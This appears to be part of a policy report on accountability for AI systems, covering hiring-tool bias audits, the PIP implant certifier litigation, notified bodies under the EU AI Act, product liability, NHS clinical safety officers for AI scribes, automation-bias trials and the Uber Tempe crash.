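The main objection to accreditation is that it could entrench weak tests. Most of the faults Gerchick and colleagues found were in audits that appeared to follow the rules. If a licensed auditor calculated the same ratios from the same incomplete data, the result would be no more informative, but employers and applicants might trust it more. One auditor in the study already stated whether tools had "passed" its audit standards, even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

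Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Combining data from different jobs is one way this can happen. In this invented example, a tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
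| Engineer | 100 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.67 |
| Office manager | 150 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 250 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

The tool favours men for one job and women for the other, but the city's rules allow an auditor to combine the two jobs, and the combined ratio is perfect. A better-qualified auditor would probably notice the problem, but she couldn't insist on separate figures with a reluctant client unless a standard required them.

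Many auditors know that the current tests are limited. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' experience conducting these audits, describes purely mathematical tests of bias as insufficient. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify problems with the law's metrics, its data requirements and the groups it includes. Their company has built software that automates the required tests. If a program can calculate the ratios, the case for a trained auditor rests on work that software can't do as easily, such as questioning where the data came from and whether the test matches how the employer uses the tool.

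Accreditation could also raise the same worry about industry influence as the EU's standards committee. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditing organisations, and three of them produced 56 percent of the reports. An accrediting body should therefore include representatives of job applicants. It should also have the power to change the tests as evidence accumulates.

The objection is therefore strongest against accrediting people to perform the existing audit, and weaker against a scheme that first improves the tests, for example by requiring separate results for each job, limits on missing data and evidence that the tool predicts performance at work. Accreditation would then give auditors a reason to apply those tests properly and some protection when a client wanted a more favorable result.

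## Certifiers and compensation: the breast implant scandal

EU member states must designate the notified bodies that examine some high-risk AI systems, whereas anyone can sell a bias audit in New York. Many of these bodies already certify other products, including medical devices, and designation has not always kept patients safe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The courts then had to decide what a certifier owes to patients, who are not its clients.

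### How PIP passed its inspections

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the implant design, which specified a gel from the supplier Nusil. By then PIP had been using a different gel for more than a year. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, dates the start of the fraud to October 2002.

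TÜV announced every visit in advance. Before each one, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and prepared documents that mentioned only that gel. In March 2010 inspectors from the French health products agency discovered the substitution, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), about 300,000 women in 65 countries were thought to have the implants. AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reports that PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

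The women could not recover much from PIP, which was bankrupt. PIP's liability insurance with Allianz covered only harm in France and its overseas territories. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice found that this limit was not unlawful discrimination by nationality (Neumann, *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*). Many women therefore sued TÜV.

### The *Schmitt* ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for 40,000 euros, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the EU court what medical device law required of a certifier.

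The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) found that notified bodies could make surprise visits, examine devices and read a manufacturer's business records, but had no general duty to do any of these. They still had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take every step necessary to establish whether the certificate could stand.

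The court also held that certifiers work to protect patients, but that EU law did not give patients a right to compensation when a certifier failed. The requirement for certifiers to carry liability insurance did not create such a right. National law determined when certifiers had to pay, but it could not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them excessively difficult to win.

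Under the ruling, certifiers do not have to search every manufacturer's files for fraud that is probably not there. But a dishonest manufacturer hides the signs that would trigger a closer look, and a certifier that examines less will see fewer of them.

### Why the German and French courts disagreed

Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. The judges in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017) accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had no reason to suspect PIP before her operation. Her lawyers argued that the danger itself was reason for suspicion, because implants belonged to the highest risk class and a manufacturer could swap the gel without anyone noticing. The judges replied that an abstract danger was not evidence against PIP. They also declined to consider material about an American warning and a French report because her side had not presented it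 properly in the lower courts.

Three years later, the same court considered a health insurer's claim for 50,287 euros to cover operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) rejected any claim based on TÜV's contract with PIP, since PIP had hired TÜV to get its implants onto the market, not to protect patients. But the judges ruled that the certification rules exist partly to protect patients, so a certifier that breaks them can be liable for the harm. They sent the case back to a Nuremberg court to reconsider.

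The French litigation changed direction several times. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes the first three decisions below. The fourth decision, made in separate cases, comes from the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Ordered TÜV to pay each claimant 3,000 euros |
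| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Reversed that judgment |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Annulled the reversal |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Accepted 13,456 women's claims and turned away 6,205 who had not shown that they had the certified model |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault, but reopened the question of what it must pay for |

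The French judges had evidence that the German judges lacked. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but did not add false purchases of Nusil gel. The records therefore showed that PIP had bought no Nusil gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, roughly as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department in November 2004. The appeal court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It concluded that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Simply asking Nusil about its deliveries would also have confirmed that PIP was using another substance.

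TÜV objected that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because an auditor would have had to separate one gel from many other materials, count the relevant implants, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. Those difficulties are a reasonable defence for missing a ten percent shortfall, but a year with no purchases is much easier to notice.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland emphasises that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. A certifier can be both a victim and at fault, and the French courts found that TÜV could have discovered the deception.

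In the German case, by contrast, both sides agreed that TÜV had not regularly looked at PIP's business records. Together, the decisions give certifiers an incentive not to open the purchase ledger, since a certifier that reads it and misses a warning may be liable, while one that never opens it may be able to say that it saw no warning. The duty to be alert should limit this defence, but the EU court did not specify how much a certifier must read to meet that duty.

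The Cour de cassation partly annulled the 2021 judgment because of a contradiction over dates. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for certified implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the anomaly the court relied on dated from 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that all the reopened cases went to the appeal court in Lyon, including those of more than 200 women living in Sweden. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that two rulings in 2024 again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

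Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the Aix-en-Provence court awarded 13 women an average of 16,555 euros. If all 13,456 women whose claims the court accepted in 2021 received that average, the total would be about 223 million euros. The real figure could be very different, because the 13 cases may not be typical and the Cour de cassation has since reopened the question of what TÜV owes.

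### Notified bodies under the AI Act

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* examines what *Schmitt* means for private certification across EU law, including for medical devices. The AI Act uses the same basic arrangement, in which the provider chooses and pays its own notified body.

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, Article 31 sets conditions for notified bodies that New York's bias auditors do not face. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It cannot offer consultancy that might compromise its judgement, and it must have enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data. It also needs liability insurance unless the state assumes liability. The EU court's reasoning in *Schmitt* suggests that this insurance requirement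 would not by itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

The Act gives notified bodies better access to evidence than TÜV used at PIP. They can examine a provider's training and testing data, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out adequate tests themselves. They can also ask for access to the trained model when other methods have failed. After certification, they must audit the provider periodically and may run further tests during those audits.

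Suppose the maker of the stroke tool tells its notified body that it trained the tool on 200,000 scans licensed from hospitals, but its invoices cover only 40,000. An auditor who saw both figures would have a warning sign much like PIP's missing gel, and would need to find out where the other scans came from. They might come from a free public collection or be copies of the same images.

The maker could also have one version of the tool certified and sell another. This is easy to do with software, but also easy to detect, because an auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the certified file with one taken from the version in a hospital. The Act does not specifically require this comparison. It requires providers to tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, but a dishonest provider would not report the change.

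The Act doesn't require surprise visits either. The EU added them for medical devices in a 2017 regulation, which requires notified bodies to make at least one unannounced audit every five years and test a sample of devices. That regulation covers the maker of the stroke tool but not a company that sells only facial recognition software.

Providers will assess most high-risk AI systems themselves, without a notified body. The main exceptions are biometric systems and many medical devices and other regulated products. Providers of biometric systems could also avoid outside assessment once the harmonised standards are in force. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority replaces the notified body.

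The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment required for systems that its AI Office supervises. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body but can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. This gives the body a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider, which still pays the fee directly.

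The number of bodies designated under the AI Act does not show how many can assess AI. Under the 2026 regulation, a body that already certifies products can also assess the AI in them if authorities have checked its independence, integrity and expertise against the Act. Such a body has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. A shortage of bodies could delay safe products and leave the available bodies less time for each file.

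### Who pays when an AI product causes harm

A person injured by an AI product will usually have a simpler claim against its manufacturer than against a certifier. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. It applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

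The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the component causes the harm. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the manufacturer's control and puts the new version into service becomes the manufacturer of that version.

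The injured person must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Suppose the stroke tool fails to flag a bleed, and the patient is left disabled. She can't inspect the model, but once she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the tool was defective if the company fails to disclose it, if the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

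One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect. If the company declared that its tool finds 90 percent of strokes, and it does, the company could argue that the tool performed as expected and that her case was among the 10 percent it misses. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court would therefore have to decide whether 90 percent was good enough, a question that the AI Act and its draft standards leave to the provider.

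The company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states can limit this defence. It should rarely help a company that failed to test its tool on older patients, since testing would have revealed the problem.

### Harms and companies the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person did not use for work. It does not compensate for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own, and only individuals can claim.

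| Harm | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective stroke tool misses a bleed and the patient is disabled | Yes, against the manufacturer |
| A faulty program deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if the loss has a financial value |
| A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity | No |
| A biased credit score costs a borrower a cheaper loan | No |
| A faulty tool forces a hospital to cancel profitable operations | No |
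| A hospital ignores the tool's instructions and a patient dies | Not against the hospital, unless it had become the manufacturer |

Many of the uses that the AI Act calls high-risk are in the middle of this table. AI systems used in hiring, credit scoring and school admissions usually harm people through lost opportunities, not injuries. People harmed in these ways must rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law. Under EU equality law, an employer must disprove discrimination once a rejected applicant has established facts that suggest it, but the applicant may struggle to establish those facts.

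The directive also omits notified bodies, auditors, individual employees and most organisations that use AI without changing it. National negligence law may still apply to them. Developers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of these gaps. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims against deployers. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output.

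In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. Under the proposal, the rejected applicant would still have had to prove fault and harm, but she would have had a clearer way to obtain the employer's records. Without it, her chances depend more on the procedural rules of the country where she sues.

### Can liability replace clear duties before sale?

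There is a reasonable case for relying on liability. Legislators can't predict every way a stroke tool might fail, while the company that built it knows more and can adapt its tests. If the company expects to pay for injuries, it has a reason to prevent them even when no rule says how.

Liability gives a company a reason to test only if it expects injured people to claim and win. Suppose extra testing would cost two million euros and prevent ten injuries, each worth 500,000 euros in damages. If every patient won, testing would save the company five million euros in damages. If only one in four discovered the cause and won, it would save 1.25 million, less than the testing cost. A company that might go bankrupt can expect to pay even less in damages. The directive lets member states compensate the victims of insolvent manufacturers through special schemes, but does not require them to create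 any.

Compensation also arrives late, and it can't undo what women with the implants went through. PIP closed in 2010, and more than a decade later French courts were still deciding what its certifier owed them. In another PIP ruling, the Cour de cassation described the uncertainty of women whose implants might rupture early and whom authorities had advised to have regular checks or, in some countries, to have the implants removed.

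Liability is therefore a poor substitute for clear duties, and works better alongside them. A patient who can show that a company broke a specific safety rule gains a presumption that the product was defective, but has a much harder argument if they can show only that the company judged its own residual risk too generously. Similarly, if the law had required auditors to compare a manufacturer's purchases with its production, PIP's certifier, TÜV, would have known what to check, and Schmitt's lawyers could have asked whether it had done so.

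A claim against a certifier or a manufacturer does not necessarily hold the person who made the judgement liable. In the litigation that led to the May 2023 ruling, the defendants were two TÜV companies, not the auditors who had visited PIP's purchasing department. Under the new directive, the manufacturer of the stroke tool would likewise have to compensate the patient, but the manager who submitted a risk file after a data scientist told him it was wrong would not.

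## AI in England's health service: a named safety officer

Software for England's National Health Service (NHS) is supposed to pass two safety assessments, each led by a named clinician. The supplier's Clinical Safety Officer assesses the product before sale, and the hospital's officer assesses it again before staff use it. Both officers must be registered health professionals, so they could lose that registration. This arrangement comes closer to creating a professional duty than any of the AI laws described so far. However, most NHS software appears to lack a record of at least one of the two assessments.

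### Two standards, two officers

The assessments follow two standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their systems, such as hospital trusts and general practices. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. They cover ordinary software as well as AI, whether or not the product is a medical device.

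Under both standards, the organisation keeps a hazard log and summarises its safety case in a clinical safety case report. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse one report for all its customers. Every hospital must still do its own assessment, because the risks depend on how and where its staff use the system.

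Officers score each hazard by combining its likelihood with its consequence. The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses this matrix, in which 5 is the highest risk:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
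| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The matrix defines likelihood in words, not numbers, so two careful officers could put the same hazard in different rows. "Medium" means that the harm is possible, "low" that it could happen but usually will not, and "very low" that the chance is close to negligible.

The officer must be a senior clinician who is registered with a body such as the General Medical Council or the Nursing and Midwifery Council and has enough training in clinical risk management. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that a single general practice may not employ anyone suitable and may need outside help.

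Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements, but NHS England says only that health bodies must "have regard to" them. This means health bodies must take the standards into account, but may be able to depart from them for a good reason. Parliament has since provided for a stricter duty. One change, in force since July 2025, replaces "have regard to" with "must comply", and another, in force since February 2026, allows the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards.

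### Tracing a missing allergy

Suppose a patient tells a hospital doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. An AI scribe, a tool that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, leaves out the remark, and the doctor approves the draft. Weeks later a second doctor sees no allergy in the record and prescribes penicillin.

Scribes do make errors like this. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and observed omissions in all of them. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. That error rate, about 2 percent, is low, but a single missing allergy can kill a patient, and one of the 46 errors was a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known".

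The scribe in this example would not count as a medical device. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published guidance in July, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), that excludes tools that only transcribe or summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. A scribe that also suggests diagnoses is a device. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry association techUK welcomed the guidance's clarity. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a scribe selects what is important enough to include, and that its summary can influence treatment.

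Previously, a scribe had to be registered as a Class I device, the lowest class, to appear on the NHS's list of suppliers. That registration did not involve an outside certifier, so patients have not lost an independent check. But device manufacturers must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. For scribes outside the device rules, more now depends on the two NHS standards.

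The supplier's safety officer, a nurse in this example, enters the missing allergy in her hazard log. Possible causes include background noise, an unfamiliar accent and a model that treats the remark as small talk. She rates the consequence as major and the likelihood as medium, for a score of 3. The developers then add a check that searches the transcript for allergies and highlights any missing from the draft note. After testing it on recorded consultations, she lowers the likelihood to very low and the score to 2. She also makes clinician review of every note a condition of use, and she signs the DCB0129 report.

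NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises the hospital trust to appoint its own officer, obtain the supplier's report and complete the DCB0160 documents. The risks it lists include missing information and automation bias. The trust's officer, a consultant physician, notices that the supplier tested the scribe on two people talking in a quiet room, but his clinics often include relatives and interpreters. He puts the likelihood back to medium. He requires doctors to enter allergies themselves in a separate field, and has staff compare a sample of notes with the transcripts each month. NHS England wants trusts to collect such data independently of the manufacturer. He signs the DCB0160 report only after simulated consultations with interpreters show that these controls work.

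| Person | Signs or approves | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's safety officer | DCB0129 safety case report | The product is safe enough to supply |
| Trust's safety officer | DCB0160 safety case report | It is safe enough in this hospital |
| Trust's senior managers | The decision to use it | They accept overall accountability |
| Doctor | Each note | The note is accurate |

Suppliers self-certify their AI scribes for NHS England's registry, and NHS England checks only that the paperwork is complete. Its staff guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes clinicians professionally responsible for the information a scribe collects on their behalf.

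Both safety cases therefore depend heavily on the doctor's review. Suppose the trust uses the scribe for 100,000 consultations a year, patients mention an allergy in 10,000 of them, and the scribe omits 200 of these (2 percent). If doctors catch 90 percent of the omissions, 20 remain in the record, compared with 100 if they catch half. An officer could describe the likelihood of harm as "low" at either catch rate, since nearly every consultation would end safely, and the score on the matrix would be the same.

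### How many systems have both assessments?

No central body monitors compliance with the standards, so Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 gave at least some figures. Together they reported 14,747 deployments of digital technology. A product used at ten trusts counts as ten deployments, because each trust needs its own assessment.

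| Documented safety case reports | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both DCB0129 and DCB0160 | 17.3% |
| DCB0129 only | 8.7% |
| DCB0160 only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because different sets of organisations answered each question. In the median organisation, 25.6 percent of deployments had both reports. Thirteen organisations, including a trust with 50 systems, had both reports for everything they used, so full compliance is achievable. Sixteen had no system with both reports.

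Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack any documented assurance. They extrapolated that number from the organisations that answered every question, which reported 5,982, by assuming that the others are similar. The others could be worse, since several had no central register of their systems and so could not answer.

The organisations also differed in what they counted. One trust reported three systems and another 1,115. The standards define a health IT system broadly enough to include some clerical software, while later NHS guidance limits the standards to products that affect patients' care in something close to real time. A trust that counted every program would look less compliant than one that counted only its patient record systems. The study did not separate AI from other software, measure how dangerous each system was, or cover general practices and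 social care. It also did not assess the quality of the reports, some of which may have been templates with little more than the product's name changed.

A missing report doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. Many of the systems are old, and a council of NHS safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble are likely to be less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years. An error in software that estimated patients' risk of heart disease went uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Years without known problems are therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has checked for faults.

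Some trusts gave less persuasive explanations. One did not ask suppliers for the DCB0129 report when it bought software, because it thought they should provide it by default, and it did not record whether they had. This fits poorly with the NHS's official comparison of safety standards, *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, which says that NHS buyers routinely check compliance with DCB0129. About three-quarters of the deployments with usable data had no evidence of compliance.

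NHS England is revising both standards. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 and a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. All the focus groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory and identified AI governance as a gap. They also asked for clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the rules, and for stricter requirements in high-risk areas. NHS England has promised to publish a response to the consultation with its proposed approach. The 2018 versions apply in the meantime.

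Making compliance compulsory would remove one excuse, but a trust that is never inspected might behave much as it does now. Oskrochi and colleagues want external checks, a central database of manufacturers' reports and a way for trusts to share their own reports. The database would take little work compared with writing the reports, and the physician in the allergy example could use it to see at once whether another hospital had found the same fault.

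### A registered clinician with little safety training

A doctor or nurse who knowingly signed a misleading safety report could have to answer to their professional regulator. The data scientist who doubted the stroke tool had no professional body to cite, but a safety officer in her position could point to the risk to their registration.

Being registered to practise medicine or nursing doesn't show that someone can judge how a company tested a language model. Drawing on their own experience, Oskrochi and colleagues put the usual training for safety officers at 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules. They think a good officer also needs to understand the technology, know how clinics work and have the confidence to challenge senior managers at awkward moments, such as just before a purchase. They recommend better training and assessment, and would let only experienced officers assess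 complex products. These reforms would make safety work in health care more of a profession without licensing everyone who builds AI.

The EU's medical device regulation creates a comparable role, the "person responsible for regulatory compliance". Under Article 15, this person needs a relevant degree and at least a year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years' experience without the degree. They must ensure that the manufacturer checks its devices before release, keeps the technical documents up to date and reports incidents. The manufacturer may not disadvantage them for doing this properly, and the same protection would help any safety officer who has to delay a launch. But they need not belong to a regulated profession, and neither a hospital that buys the device nor the maker of an AI scribe that falls outside the device rules has to appoint an equivalent.

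### Do doctors become "liability sinks"?

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that a doctor who works with AI can end up absorbing the blame for it, as a heat sink absorbs heat. In their example, a system recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept or override the recommendation but may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If she follows bad advice, she may be legally responsible for a decision she had little means of checking. Lawton and colleagues see the same problem in cars that hand control back to the driver less than a second before a crash.

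The argument depends on whom an injured patient can most easily sue. In English law an employer must pay for an employee's negligence, so a patient who shows that the doctor was careless can recover money from the hospital. A claim against the software company is harder because the patient must find and prove a defect in a system that even experts may not understand, and the UK's 1987 product liability law appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. The EU's new directive does cover software, but it does not apply in England. A doctor who loses a case can ask the software company to contribute, but its contract may rule this out.

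*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an ethics paper, argues that leaving liability with doctors is a problem even if hospitals usually pay the damages. A lawsuit can still harm a doctor professionally and personally, and a developer that expects no liability has little reason to make its system safer than profit requires. Professional regulators can also remove poor clinicians from practice, but they have no such power over developers.

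NHS England's guidance on AI scribes suggests that the trust may bear as much liability as the doctor. If nobody can identify another liable party, or the supplier has too little insurance, liability may default to the trust because a trust cannot delegate its duty of care to patients. The trust could still sue the supplier, and NHS England urges trusts to divide responsibilities clearly in their contracts. NHS England concedes that there is little case law on any of this.

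Doctors can reasonably be held responsible for some errors. The doctor in the allergy example heard the patient mention penicillin, and can notice that the note omits it without knowing anything about the model. The doctor with the insulin recommendation can't check it against something they heard. The liability sink argument is therefore stronger for AI that gives advice than for AI that takes notes, although a doctor who approves thirty notes at the end of a clinic may not remember every conversation. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that the MHRA's approach relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

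Lawton and colleagues would prefer to change the tools. Instead of recommending insulin, the system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to decide. They think clinicians should be much more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understand and control.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Whether it is fair or useful to rely on the doctor depends partly on how often doctors notice that the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors bad advice.

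*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of doctors in both groups consulted the AI.

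Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice in only three. If the flawed advice affected scores only in those three cases, the gap there would have been about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

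Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
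|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulation, with 223 health professionals, wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. Correct advice made them much more accurate, so a hospital could also harm patients by removing the AI.

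*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial of a medical model called AMIE. General cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5 percent of the model's responses. They usually identified them, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. But these false statements had arisen naturally and the cardiologists often described them as mild, whereas the errors in the Pakistani trial were deliberate and clinically significant.

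None of these experiments reproduces an ordinary clinic, because their error rates, three of six cases or 12 of 40, are far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Doctors might check more carefully when errors are frequent, and a scribe that has been right for weeks gives them a reason to stop checking. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that published evidence on AI scribes covers time saved and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors. The 90 percent and 50 percent catch rates in the allergy example are both guesses, and a real safety officer would have little better evidence to use.

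Better warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so the warning might fail when all the models make the same mistake.

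These results are a problem for laws that treat human oversight as a safeguard in itself. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, but wrong advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had been trained to evaluate AI critically. The Act also requires deployers to choose competent overseers, and the very experienced radiologists were surely competent. A law could instead require evidence that the oversight works. For example, the scribe's supplier could remove allergies from a sample of draft notes in simulated consultations and count how many the doctors restore. If they restored only half, neither safety officer could honestly treat the doctor's review as a strong control, and the supplier would have to improve the scribe or add another check.

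## Automated vehicles: from the blamed driver to the authorised company

Companies that test self-driving cars have often relied on a person behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes, much as AI scribes depend on a doctor's review. This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to a crime. Britain has since passed a law that makes a company, not the person in the driving seat, responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. Managers can go to prison if the company misleads the regulator.

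### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road at night, with Uber's software in control and one employee in the driver's seat. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

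| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Moving along the next lane and not moving, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
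| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert to the driver; plan to slow down gradually |

The driver took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

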